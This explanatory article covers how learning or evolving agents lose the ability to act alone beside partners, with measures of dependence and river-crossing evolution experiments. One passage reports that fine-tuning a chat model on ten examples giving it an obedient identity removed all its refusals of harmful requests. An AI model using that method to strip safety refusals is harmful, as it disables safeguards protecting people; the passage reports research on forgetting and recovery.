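# How agents that adapt to partners can lose the ability to act alone

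## Solo ability, partners and what counts as losing a skill

Solo ability is how well an agent achieves its own goal when no partner is present. Agents that learn or evolve beside a partner sometimes lose part of this ability, often because the partner takes over work the agent would otherwise do. The loss may show only when the partner leaves or stops. Researchers have observed it in simulated creatures, in software that learns from reward, and in language models that train together with a library of written instructions. They have used different names for it and different measurements, which can give opposite results for the same agent.

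The same failure to act alone can have several causes, and only some of them involve losing a skill. For example, Ana and Ben share a kitchen. Ben could make a decent dinner when they moved in, but Ana likes cooking and does it every evening. Three years later Ana moves out, and on the first night alone Ben has no dinner. Ben may have forgotten how to cook. Or Ben may never have known much beyond pasta, and missed three years in which someone living alone would have learned more. Or Ben may still be able to cook, but be sitting at the table waiting for dinner out of habit.

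### Agents, learning and evolution

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning the agent improves by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the agent's goal by this reward, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Reward usually scores outcomes regardless of who caused them, so if Ben is rewarded for having food on his plate, he gets the same reward when Ana cooks it.

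Neuroevolution instead produces a working network through a process modelled on natural selection. A program might start with a hundred networks that have random weights, test each on the task, keep the best twenty, and replace the rest with altered and recombined copies of those twenty. It then repeats the cycle. The score used to choose which networks to keep is called fitness.

Coevolution is evolution in which the success of each population's members depends on another population that is also evolving. The usual definition in computing is a little looser. Yong and Miikkulainen (2010), in *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, require only that the fitness evaluations of the evolving individuals interact, whether those individuals are in one population or several. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, apply the term more broadly,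 to language-model agents that put adaptive pressure on one another and on their environment. Co-adaptation is a better name for this wider case, in which two or more learners of any kind change in response to one another, including reinforcement learners that adjust to each other's habits but do not evolve.

Fitness under coevolution is relative to the other agents. The textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* warns that competitive coevolution does not guarantee improvement in any absolute sense, since an individual can score higher merely by exploiting the weaknesses of its current rivals. Cooperation raises a similar problem. A score that rises during partnered training may reflect a better agent, a better partner, or two agents that have adapted to each other. The training curve therefore does not measure solo ability, which has to be tested with the partner removed.

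Barnes (2021), in *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, a thesis about agents that evolve to cross a river, uses "interference" for any effect, good or bad, of one agent's actions on another's pursuit of its goal. The effect can be unintended, and it can travel through the shared environment. If Ana and Ben share a flat, Ana interferes with Ben when she stocks the fridge or leaves a pan dirty. If Ben eats what Ana buys and cooks without sharing the expense or the work, that is exploitation. If Ana cooks only because Ben shops, and neither would eat without the other, that is codependence. If Ana leaves, that is partner removal, a term that also covers a partner who stays but does nothing. If a new flatmate with different habits takes her place, that is partner replacement.

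### Four measures

S₀ is an agent's solo score before partnered training, and S₁ is its solo score afterwards. P₀ and P₁ are its scores with the partner at the same two times. C is the solo score of a control, a comparable agent that trains alone for the same length of time.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Solo loss | S₀ − S₁ | The agent alone, before and after partnered training |
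| Forgone solo ability | C − S₁ | A control that trained alone and the agent that trained with a partner, both tested alone |
| Dependence | P₁ − S₁ | The same agent with and without its partner |
| Recovery cost | The least solo practice that brings the solo score back to S₀ | The practice needed to regain the old level |

Before partnered training, a hypothetical warehouse robot packs 30 in 100 orders correctly by itself and 35 with a partner. After some months working with that partner, it packs 45 correctly by itself and 85 with the partner. A second robot of the same make, which spent those months practising alone, packs 70 correctly by itself.

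The robot's solo loss is 30 − 45 = −15, which is a gain. Its dependence has gone from 5 to 40. An engineer who looked only at solo loss would report that partnered work had taught the robot to pack, and one who looked only at dependence would report that the robot had become far more reliant on help. Both reports are correct. A line of algebra shows how they fit together:

rise in dependence = (P₁ − P₀) + (S₀ − S₁)

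Here that is 50 + (−15) = 35. With the partner held fixed, dependence rises whenever partnered performance improves faster than solo performance, even if both are improving. The robot's recovery cost is zero because it has lost no solo ability. But its forgone solo ability is 70 − 45 = 25, so it packs much worse alone than it otherwise would have.

The same disagreement appears in real systems. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, studied language-model agents that train alongside a skill bank, a store of short written instructions that the system revises as the agent learns. Here the bank is the partner. Without the bank, an agent trained with a method called SkillRL succeeded on 21.7% of simulated household tasks at the start and 73.3% at the last checkpoint. With the bank, its success rate rose from 5.2% to 88.8%. Every test used the final version of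 the bank, so only the agent changed over training. Its dependence therefore rose from −16.5 points, when the bank lowered its success rate, to +15.5.

On simulated science experiments, with a different training method, the agent's success without the bank fell from 45.8% at the first checkpoint to 33.9% at the last, while its success with the bank rose from 28.5% to 50.3%. The agent had already had some training by the first checkpoint, so the 11.9-point fall is only a partial measure of solo loss. Dependence (success with the bank minus success without it) rose from −17.3 to +16.4 points, almost exactly as it had on the household tasks. The change in dependence alone therefore doesn't show that the household agent gained some 52 points of solo ability while this one lost 12.

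Solo loss has a weakness too, because a fall in the solo score does not show that the partner caused it. Feng and colleagues also trained an agent on the household tasks with no skill bank at any stage. Its score reached 87.5% near step 125 but fell to 53.1% by step 150, a drop of 34 points with no partner involved. Training runs are sometimes unstable, and in a before-and-after comparison, a drop caused by that instability would look like an effect of the partner.

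A control guards against this mistake, but the experimenter must choose which point in the control's training to use for comparison. Feng and colleagues compared the average of the control's last five checkpoints, 70.6%, with the 57.6% scored by an agent that had trained with a skill bank and was now working without one. They interpreted the 13-point gap as standalone ability traded away. Using the control's peak score would have widened the gap to 30 points, while using its final score would have put the agent trained with the bank 4.5 points ahead. The two sets of tests also differed in their number of tasks and simulator version, and in the paper's main series of tests, SkillRL's final agent scored 73.3% without the bank, slightly above the control's average. The paper offers the comparison as a supporting observation, and it would be unwise to give it more weight than that.

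Recovery cost has the longest history of the four. Psychologists' first formal measure of forgetting, which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, was the time a learner saves when relearning the same material. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) used both this measure and the more common before-and-after test to study catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of an earlier task after a network trains on a later one. The networks learned to tell two kinds of handwritten digit apart, then two other kinds, then repeated both tasks in the same order. Each phase lasted until the network held 90% accuracy for five consecutive steps.

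The ranking of training methods depended on the measure. RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the original pair, while plain gradient descent, the simplest of the four methods tested, did best on relearning speed. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, accuracy on the original pair fell below 0.1% under all four methods. Judged by accuracy alone, every network had lost the skill completely, but the networks still differed in how fast they relearned, in the same pattern as before. Ashley and colleagues recommend always measuring both. Their networks had no partners, but the lesson applies directly to agents that do. Measuring the drop in solo performance without measuring how much retraining it takes to recover leaves out how much of the skill remains.

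### Erased, never learned or untriggered

A solo score near zero can have three explanations. Training may have erased the skill from the network, or the agent may never have learned it. The skill may also be untriggered, meaning that the network still has it but the current situation does not bring it out.

Running a saved copy from before partnered training, without a partner, shows whether the agent had the skill to begin with. If that copy also fails, there was no skill to lose, and the remaining question is whether a control trained alone would have learned it. Tests of the finished agent can't fully replace the saved copy, so a team that keeps only its final network loses this evidence. An agent that has lost every trace of a skill and one that never had it will both fail now and learn slowly later.

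A different kind of test is needed to tell whether a skill has been erased or just isn't being triggered. The simplest is to change the cue. With language models, a differently worded prompt sometimes restores an ability that had seemed lost. With an agent in a simulated world, researchers can vary how the partner's help is removed. An agent that has always trained with another figure in view may fail in an empty room because it has never seen one, so it makes sense to test it once with the partner absent and once with the partner present but motionless. If the agent succeeds under any of these conditions, the skill survived. Failing under all of them is weaker evidence that the skill is gone, since the right cue may be one that nobody tried.

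Brief retraining is a stronger test of whether a skill has been lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model from various stages, retrained each on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero on the test. The copy from the stage when accuracy had fallen to about 10% scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training on the new people still scored 96%.

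The design works well because the facts are independent, so knowing one invented person's birthday does not help an agent work out another's. Most of what an agent does lacks this independence. An agent that practises half the routes through a maze may well work out the rest from scratch, so its success on those would not prove that it remembered them. Testing such skills requires a novice, a comparable agent that never had the skill and goes through the same brief practice. If the tested agent improves much faster than the novice, some part of the skill had survived. If they improve at the same rate, the skill was erased or was never there, and testing the copy saved before partnered training shows which.

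A skill can also be untriggered at one moment and erased at another in the same network. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained networks only on new facts and tracked their recall of certain old ones. Recall collapsed, then partly recovered although the networks never saw the old facts again, and then declined slowly for good. In a simplified model, most of the old facts were still partly readable at the lowest point of the collapse. The network ranked the correct answer above the others in its group, but answers from the group it was now learning scored higher. The collapse was a loss of access, and the slow decline afterwards was real damage. A single solo test after partnered training could fall anywhere on such a curve, so several tests spread over the training run are much more informative.

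Measuring an agent's dependence on a partner helps little with this diagnosis. Feng and colleagues chose not to score their agents on how much performance drops when the skill bank is removed, because the drop is the same size whether the bank held knowledge the agent had no way to absorb or strategies it should have absorbed but didn't. The same reasoning applies to partners generally.

### Two hard cases

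Some tasks are beyond any single agent. One person cannot carry a piano upstairs, even with practice, but two can. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, call this required cooperation. Every solo score on such a task is zero, so solo loss and forgone solo ability are also zero, while dependence equals the whole partnered score. Barnes reports a stricter definition from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, under which an agent is dependent only if it cannot reach its goal through its own actions, and the piano carriers meet that definition too.

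The two carriers depend on each other because a piano takes two people to carry, not because either has lost an ability. High dependence is evidence of a lost or missed skill only where some agent could do the task alone, which is not always easy to establish. One successful solo run by any comparable agent proves that the task can be done alone, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because the agents may just have trained badly. Zhang and Kambhampati showed that deciding whether a planning problem requires cooperation is intractable in general, but they also identified conditions that give rise to the requirement. If none of these holds, a single agent can solve the problem.

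The cooking game Overcooked, a common test of teamwork between people and machines, contains both sorts of task. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses one kitchen layout in which neither player can make soup without the other and another in which one player can do everything. In the second kind of kitchen, a team with an idle member can earn about as much as a team that cooperates, and a human player may make up for an agent that contributes nothing. If an agent idles while its partner cooks, its measured dependence on the partner is large because the two share a score, even though the final soup is the only part of the partner's work it needs.

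Biswas and colleagues count interdependent actions, in which one player's move makes the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This count was consistently low across the teams they tested, even where rewards were high. It is a useful check on claims about cooperation, but it does not measure solo ability, since a player who takes an onion from the counter might have been able to fetch one. Removing each player in turn is more informative. Neuroevolution researchers do something similar when they score a network with and without one of its neurons to find out what that neuron contributes. If the team still makes soup without the agent but not without its partner, the agent was relying on its partner's work. A solo test with a fair chance to practise would then show whether the agent could cook alone.

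The other hard case is an agent that does nothing when alone but relearns almost immediately. Suppose it scored 80 alone before partnered training, now scores 0 alone, the largest possible loss, and returns to 80 after a few practice attempts. It seems most sensible to say that this agent has lost its solo ability, meaning how well it performs alone now, but kept the skill.

Behaviour can disappear and return this quickly. Zheng and colleagues took a chat model, LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, that resisted every harmful request in a standard test set, and trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. It then resisted none of them. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. The model lost a habit of refusing, which is the reverse of the imagined agent's problem, and refusing is easy to learn. Ten examples might have taught it to a model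 that never had the habit, so the fast recovery doesn't show that any of the original habit remained. Training a novice on the same examples would resolve that doubt.

How much the loss matters depends on whether the agent still learns once it is in use. Many systems run with fixed weights, so an agent that does nothing when alone will go on doing nothing, even if it could have recovered the skill with little training in a laboratory. An agent that keeps learning may also fail to recover, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the agent tries. If it always waits for its partner, it will not have the successes it needs to relearn the skill. Being able to recover with little training therefore helps only if somebody arranges the practice.

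## Exploitation and codependence in the river-crossing experiments

River-crossing experiments in a simulated world offer an unusually detailed example of evolved agents that seem to lose the ability to act alone. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality* (2020), Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis evolved ten agents that could each cross the river unaided, then put them in pairs and let them continue evolving. In every pair, at least one agent changed its behaviour. Usually it stopped building bridges and crossed on its partner's instead. Barnes's thesis covers the same experiments at greater length and corrects one of the paper's tables.

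The researchers were interested in software systems that share an environment without knowing about one another. In a 2019 talk, Barnes and colleagues described how such systems detect each other only as unexplained changes in their surroundings. The experiments are well suited to studying how agents lose the ability to act alone, because every agent could reach its goal alone before it had a partner.

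### The river and the payoffs

The River Crossing Dilemma is a 19-by-19 grid world in which a river separates two banks. Each agent has two objects to collect, called Resources, one on its own bank and one on the far bank. It cannot touch the other agent's Resources, but the agents share the river and eight Stones, four on each bank. An agent that steps into the water drowns, so it needs a bridge to cross. Because the river is two cells deep, a bridge takes two Stones dropped in the same spot.

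The Resource on the near bank is there to get evolution started. In an older version of the task, with one Resource across the water, agents came to associate it with reward only if they had first encountered a river with a ready-made crossing. Otherwise, evolution resembled random search.

An agent's score, or payoff, is

p = r/2 − 0.1 × s(s + 1)/2 − f

where r is the number of Resources it collects, s is the number of Stones it puts in the river itself, and f is 1 if it drowns and 0 otherwise. Each Stone costs more than the last: 0.1 for the first, 0.2 for the second and 0.3 for the third. A partner's Stones cost the agent nothing. An agent that builds the whole bridge therefore scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If each agent places one Stone, both score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that crosses on a bridge its partner built scores 1.0, and the builder still gets 0.7.

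The table gives an agent's score for each combination, assuming that it always collects the near Resource and crosses whenever there is a bridge.

| | Partner places 0 | Partner places 1 | Partner places 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Agent places 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent places 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The 2020 paper's version of this table omitted the 0.5 for the near Resource. Barnes's thesis restores it, which shrinks the penalty for failing to cross. An agent that stops building and finds no bridge drops from 0.7 to 0.5, rather than to 0 as in the earlier table. The next section covers how reliable a partner must be for that risk to be worth taking.

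Barnes classes the task as a Snowdrift Game, named after a story about two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the usual version, a driver whose partner is already shovelling does best by staying in the car, so shared work tends to break down. The river task differs slightly because when each agent is placing one Stone, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Placing none would cut an agent's score from 0.9 to 0.5, and placing two would cut it to 0.7. Sharing also gives the highest combined score, 1.8, compared with 1.7 when one agent exploits the other.

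In theory, then, sharing is as stable as exploitation and slightly better for the pair, but in the experiments it was rare and seldom lasted. A likely reason is that one Stone is useless unless the partner adds another in the same place. If the partner doesn't, the agent that placed it gets 0.4, the lowest score in the table, whereas an agent that places two Stones gets 0.7 whatever the partner does.

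### A controller that cannot detect a partner

Each agent's controller has two layers. The upper layer is a neural network with six inputs, four hidden units and three outputs, joined by 36 connections. The yes-or-no inputs record whether the agent is standing on grass, a Resource, water or a Stone, whether it is carrying a Stone, and whether there is a half-built bridge anywhere in the river. The outputs determine whether the agent approaches, avoids or ignores Resources, Stones and water. Evolution changes only the weights in this layer.

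The lower layer turns these preferences into movement. It gives every cell of the grid a number, high for things to approach and low for things to avoid. The high values spread into neighbouring cells and fade with distance, and the agent always steps to the adjacent cell with the highest value. It breaks ties at random, so the same network can take different routes on different runs and get different results. An agent automatically picks up a Stone when it steps on one and drops it when it arrives next to the water.

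Evolution mostly has to find what agents should approach and when. A builder must avoid water when its hands are empty and approach it when carrying a Stone, so agents must first evolve to avoid the deadly river and then evolve an exception for when they are carrying a Stone.

The agent has no input that directly indicates a partner's presence. If the partner drops one Stone in the river, the agent's half-built-bridge input switches on, just as it would for the agent's own Stone. Otherwise, the agent can notice the partner only through a blocked cell, a missing Stone, or a bridge the agent did not build.

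Exploiting a partner requires much simpler behaviour than building a bridge. A network could do it by always approaching Resources, always avoiding water and ignoring Stones. Alone, an agent with this network would collect the near Resource, wander about its own bank and score 0.5. Cells that an agent avoids pass no value on to their neighbours, so the far Resource's value would not spread across the river. Once a partner completed a bridge, the value would spread across it, and the agent would follow it to the far Resource and score 1.0. The network would exploit any builder, even though it contains no information about builders. Barnes stresses that cooperation and exploitation in this world can emerge but cannot be intended.

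Each named agent in the experiments is a population of 25 networks. In every generation, three networks drawn at random get up to 500 moves each, and a slightly mutated offspring of the best two replaces the worst. Since only one network changes per generation, 500,000 generations replace the population about 20,000 times. When two agents evolve together, each has its own population, and the reported scores are those of the best network in each.

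### Alone, then paired, then evolving together

In the first stage, ten populations evolved alone for 500,000 generations, starting from random weights. All ten agents, labelled A to J, were building bridges by about generation 50,000 and kept doing so to the end. Agent F was typical, with its best network scoring 0.5 at first, from the near Resource, and 0.7 once it had learned to build.

The ten out of ten result doesn't show how often the method succeeds. In a separate series of 100 solo runs with the same method and number of generations, only 23 agents learned to cross. If 23% is the true rate, ten successes in a row would happen about once in 2.4 million attempts. Barnes introduces the ten as "goal-achieving agents", so the researchers probably picked ten that had succeeded. This is fine for studying how agents lose an ability, because they must have it first.

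The second stage put the ten agents into ten random pairs for another 500,000 generations but stopped evolution, so their networks did not change. The outcomes depended heavily on the pairing. In some pairs one agent exploited the other, in some both did about as well as they had alone, and in others one or both failed. Agent B exploited H, became erratic and often failed when paired with G, and could not reach its goal when paired with F. B's partners performed much as they had alone.

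An intact skill could misfire here. Suppose B is carrying its second Stone to the river when F drops one in and completes the bridge. B now senses a carried Stone and no half-built bridge, exactly as it does when starting a bridge from scratch, so it may start another. Barnes suggests that this kind of interference can make agents keep adding Stones at a growing penalty, or even walk into the river. Because their networks are unchanged, the agents would still have the skill and would succeed again as soon as they were alone.

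In the third stage, the researchers resumed evolution, arranging the same ten agents into 30 random pairs and letting each pair evolve together for 1,500,000 generations. The most common outcome was exploitation, and Barnes reports that at least one agent in every pair lost the ability to reach its goals alone.

### Agents B and F

Barnes describes B and F as the most extreme case and divides their history into four phases. For the first 500,000 generations, B mostly failed, while F usually scored 0.7 or more. For the next 400,000, F mostly scored 0.9 or more, meaning it crossed after placing one Stone or none, and B's score jumped between 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The two then shared the work, each placing one Stone. In the last phase, B's population stopped placing Stones, and F's went back to building the whole bridge, which B used to cross.

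During the second phase F often relied on B's work to cross, but by the end the roles had reversed. Neither agent had to detect the other for these changes to occur. A network in B's population that placed one Stone did well as long as networks in F's population added the second. When they no longer did, different networks in B's population scored best and left offspring, which changed the conditions for F.

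B's scores in the first phase do not show when it lost the ability to build alone. Barnes writes that B lost its ability to achieve its goal, but B had already failed beside F in the second stage, when its network could not change. Its low scores at the start of coevolution must therefore have begun with F interfering with a skill B still had. Selection would then have favoured any version of B that coped better with F around, whether or not it could still build alone.

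### Agent D and its unreliable partners

Agent D had a different history with its partner, F. In the early generations they occasionally exploited each other, but neither built bridges regularly enough for the other to depend on them. Both scores then fell to 0.5 and stayed there for a time, until D evolved bridge-building again and F's population settled into crossing on D's bridges. D's score still occasionally rose above 0.7, which means F sometimes contributed a Stone. Since agents pick up and drop Stones automatically, some of these contributions may have been accidental.

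D and G shared the work for about the first 150,000 generations. G then alternated between placing one Stone and placing none. A version of D that placed one Stone scored 0.9 when G added another and 0.4 when it did not, while a version that placed two scored 0.7 every time. Because G was unreliable, D's population eventually settled on building alone and so remained independent. With a dependable builder across the river, G no longer needed to build. It stopped and, by Barnes's account, lost the ability to reach its goal by itself.

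The other pairs that Barnes describes show the same pattern. The exploiter occasionally helps, but too unpredictably for its partner's population to stop building. Exploitation in this world tends to leave one competent agent per pair, because a population that stops building does well only while the other keeps building.

Which agent ends up competent depends on the pairing. F was the same agent at the start of each pairing, able to build, but it finished as the builder with B and as the exploiter with D and E. An engineer who tested F only after its time with B would have found that it could build, and would have had no warning that it became an exploiter with the other two.

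### Telling the relations apart

Barnes and colleagues define interference broadly enough to include all these cases. They contrast their definition with Maja Matarić's 1994 thesis, in which she uses the word only for harm and calls unplanned help implicit cooperation. Under the broad definition, B was interfered with both by F, which made it fail in the second stage, and by H, which built it a bridge.

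Dependence in Castelfranchi's strict sense, where an agent cannot succeed by its own actions, is the extreme case of interference. B did not depend on H in this sense. It crossed on H's bridge, but it still had the network that had built bridges by itself for hundreds of thousands of generations. After evolving with F, B may well have become strictly dependent. Whether or not it had, it would behave the same way in the pair, placing no Stones and scoring 1.0.

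An agent exploits its partner when it benefits from work that the partner does, and two agents are codependent when each needs the other. In the final phase B exploited F, because F lost 0.3 by building a bridge that both used. F did not need B, so the two were not codependent. They were codependent in the third phase, when each was placing one Stone and neither could have crossed on that alone. Barnes uses "codependence" more loosely, both for the whole history of B and F, since what each evolved depended on the other, and for exploiters in general. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates pairs in which only one agent would fail without its partner from pairs in which both would.

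The payoffs show what should happen if the partner disappears and the remaining agent goes on placing the same number of Stones.

| Pattern in the pair | Stones placed | Scores together | Expected scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | 2 and 2 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| One exploits the other | 0 and 2 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| They share the work | 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

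An exploiter's dependence is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the dependence of an agent that shares the work is also 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4). Distinguishing exploitation from codependence therefore requires testing both agents, because an exploiter's partner, the builder, has a dependence of zero.

### Whether the skill had really gone

The expected solo scores in the table are only predictions. The claim that no pair kept two capable agents is inferred from how the agents scored together. Neither the 2020 paper nor Barnes's account of the 30 pairs reports testing each agent alone afterwards. Both discuss that situation only hypothetically, saying that an exploiter has "forgotten" how to use Stones and would be in trouble if it suddenly found itself alone.

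The second stage shows why the missing test matters. B exploited H and failed when paired with F, but it could still build in both cases because its network had not changed. So neither crossing on a partner's bridge nor failing in a pair proves that an agent has lost the ability to build. If its partner always finishes the bridge first, an exploiter that would build when nobody else did can look the same as one whose network no longer responds to Stones.

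The period when D and F both fell to 0.5 is much stronger evidence of a lost skill than a score of 1.0 beside a busy builder. The best networks in both populations were then placing no Stones and crossing no bridges. Each was working beside a partner that offered no usable help, in nearly the same conditions as in the solo stage, where it had scored 0.7. This was close to an accidental solo test, and both agents failed it. If we read it that way, each had a solo loss of about 0.2, which in this world means it could no longer cross at all. The test was not perfectly clean, because the partner was still on the map and could get in the way.

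The payoff also doesn't fully show what agents did. Barnes treats any score below 0.7 as a failure to reach the goal. But an agent that places three Stones and collects both Resources scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as an agent that places one Stone and never crosses. When B's score dropped to 0.4 in its second phase with F, Barnes took it to be placing one Stone and failing to cross. From the score alone, B could equally have crossed inefficiently by placing three Stones, in which case it might succeed alone, whereas it probably would not if Barnes's reading is right.

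A direct test would have taken little effort. The researchers could have run each pair's final networks alone and counted the crossings, repeating the runs many times because ties were broken randomly. They could then have let the networks that failed evolve alone and compared them with new random populations.

There is good reason to think that little of the skill had survived. An exploiter's population may go hundreds of thousands of generations without needing to build, while mutation keeps altering its weights. Spontaneous loss is also unlikely, since in the solo stage all ten agents kept the skill for some 450,000 generations after learning it. However, the paired runs lasted more than three times as long, and a proper control would have kept the same agents evolving alone for the full 1,500,000 generations.

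### Agents that never had the skill

The separate series of 100 runs began from random weights, so it shows the effect of meeting a partner before learning anything. The researchers evolved the same 100 starting populations alone for 500,000 generations and with randomly generated partners for 1,500,000.

| Final score | Evolved alone | Evolved with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (placed two Stones and crossed) | 23 | 23 |
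| 0.9 (placed one Stone and crossed) | 0 | 5 |
| 1.0 (placed none and crossed) | 0 | 22 |
| Below 0.7 | 77 | 50 |

Having a partner more than doubled the number of agents that reached their goal, from 23 to 50. It did not raise the number that placed two Stones and crossed, even with three times as long to learn. The average scores, 0.546 alone and 0.676 together, match what they would be if every failing agent had collected only the near Resource.

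These figures also suggest that nearly all builders were exploited. The table covers only the agent that starts in the top left corner, but the results for the other position are much the same. If 22 agents in the top left position crossed on a partner's bridge, roughly 22 in the other position should have done so too, and their partners would make up nearly all of the 23 builders in the table.

The 22 exploiters cannot be counted as agents that lost the ability to act alone, because there is no evidence that they could ever build. Barnes and colleagues were less careful about this in 2020. In a variant of the experiment that regularly added random newcomers to the population, more than half the paired agents ended with a score of 1.0, and the researchers inferred that these agents would lose the knowledge needed to succeed alone. The thesis adds that they might never have evolved that knowledge.

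It is also unclear whether these agents had forgone any ability to act alone. Even if none of the exploiters or sharers could build a bridge, 23 in 100 paired agents still could, the same proportion as in the solo group. But the solo group ran for only a third as many generations, and more of its agents might have learned to build if it had continued to 1,500,000.

### How far the result reaches

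The 30 coevolved pairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because they reuse ten agents. Each agent is in six pairs on average, so a peculiarity of one agent could affect a fifth of the results. Barnes plots five pairs and describes the rest as similar, but does not report how many ended in exploitation, sharing or anything else.

All the runs described here also use one fixed map, with the Stones and Resources always in the same places, so solo ability means the ability to cross one particular river. Agents that had learned to build on many maps might retain the skill better or worse. There is never more than one other agent, and the task never changes. Barnes and colleagues warn that the effects could be very different with more agents or another task.

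The design of the controller may make agents more likely to lose the ability to act alone. A network that could detect a partner might evolve to build when alone and wait when accompanied, which would let it exploit a builder without losing its solo ability. These networks have no such input, and their 36 connections leave little room for separate solo and social behaviours. They can respond only to indirect signs of a partner, such as a half-built bridge. Barnes later tested two changes to the agents, a pull towards the population's typical behaviour and neurons that can temporarily switch off part of a network, but neither let the agents detect a partner.

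## Why selection discards an ability that a partner supplies

An evolving population can lose an ability in two ways. In adaptive loss, individuals without the ability do better than those with it, so selection removes it. In neutral decay, the ability does not affect how well individuals do, so selection does not remove mutations that damage it. Ben giving away his pans because Ana's fill the cupboards resembles adaptive loss. Leaving them to rust in a damp cellar resembles neutral decay, though he would still have nothing to cook with when Ana moves out.

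It is often hard to tell whether a trait was lost through selection or neutral decay. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* points to growing evidence that selection can favour losing traits that take a lot of energy to maintain, such as the eyes of cave fish, although biologists have often attributed that loss to neutral decay. The distinction matters for evolved agents because the two processes run at very different speeds and respond to different remedies.

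### How often an agent must be alone

Suppose an agent is alone in a fraction q of its runs and has a helpful partner in the rest. A version of the agent that lacks the skill saves c in each partnered run, because it does not pay for work that the partner will do anyway. It loses b in each run alone. Its average advantage over a version that keeps the skill is

(1 − q)c − qb

Selection favours losing the skill when this is positive, which rearranges to

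q < c/(b + c)

In the river-crossing task, if the partner always builds, c is 0.3, the score lost by using the two Stones. b depends on what a non-builder does when there is no bridge. If it stays on its own bank, it scores 0.5 instead of the builder's 0.7, so b is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Even if agents spent half their runs alone, selection would then favour one that cannot build. If the non-builder collects the near Resource and then walks into the river, it scores −0.5, so b is 1.2 and the threshold falls to 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

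A partner that is present but does not help affects the score in the same way as no partner, so the formula also shows how reliable a partner must be for waiting to do better than building. An agent that waits safely on its bank does better than a builder if its partner builds in more than 40% of runs. With the uncorrected payoff table of 2020, the threshold would be 70%.

| What the agent does instead of building | c | b | Pays if help fails in fewer than |
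|---|---|---|---|
| Places no Stones and stays on its bank | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% of runs |
| Places no Stones and drowns if there is no bridge | 0.3 | 1.2 | 20% of runs |
| Places one Stone and relies on the partner for the other | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% of runs |

The last row shows that continuing to share the work would have benefited agent D only if G had helped in more than 60% of runs.

These thresholds assume that selection acts on average scores. In the river-crossing experiments, a network only had to avoid coming last of three, so how often it lost mattered more than by how much. If each of the three were alone, a non-builder would rank below a builder whether it drowned or stayed on its bank.

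The saving can also be smaller than 0.3, because an agent that still has the skill may cross when its partner finishes the bridge first, as B did beside H in the stage without evolution. For such an agent, c may be close to zero, and any loss of the skill is closer to neutral decay.

### When keeping the skill costs nothing

If c is zero, losing the skill is never an advantage, but the skill may still disappear because an individual without it is worse off by only qb on average. The skill persists only if that disadvantage outweighs mutation, which keeps producing individuals without the skill, and drift, the random change that occurs when some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others.

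Suppose an agent is alone in one run in 1,000 (q = 0.001), and having the skill raises its score in those runs by b = 0.2. Lacking the skill then lowers its average score by qb = 0.0002, when a typical score is about 1. If mutation destroys the skill in more than about one offspring in 5,000, the skill will be lost faster than selection can remove the agents that lack it. Drift matters more in small populations. As a rule of thumb, it outweighs selection against any disadvantage much smaller than one divided by the population size, which is 0.04 for a population of 25. If an agent is never alone, qb is zero and selection does nothing to preserve its solo ability.

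In *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007), Masel, King and Maughan modelled a population that can adjust to a change in its surroundings but rarely has to. Mutation destroys this ability at a rate m per generation, individuals without it have an advantage s, and occasionally a change in conditions kills everyone who lacks it. In constant conditions, the time until the whole population has lost the ability depends mainly on the term 1/(m + s/2). If m is one in 100,000 and s is zero, that term is 100,000 generations. Raising s to just 0.2% reduces it to about 1,000. Population size makes little difference, because the time grows only with its logarithm.

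In the same model, rare crises can preserve the ability. If a large population would take 18,000 generations to lose it in constant conditions, a crisis at least every 1,000 generations or so keeps it for an expected hundred million generations or more. If the species is split into several populations, a crisis every 14,000 generations or so is enough. These crises kill every individual without the ability. Selection is much weaker on a lone river-crossing agent that scores 0.5 instead of 0.7.

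Evidence for neutral decay comes from genes that organisms use only in some conditions. Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, combined data on thale cress, a small weed common in laboratories, from more than 300 studies and 200 experimental treatments. Genes active in fewer treatments had accumulated more changes to the proteins they encode, but showed no stronger signs that selection had favoured those changes. One would expect this pattern if selection on those genes was just weaker.

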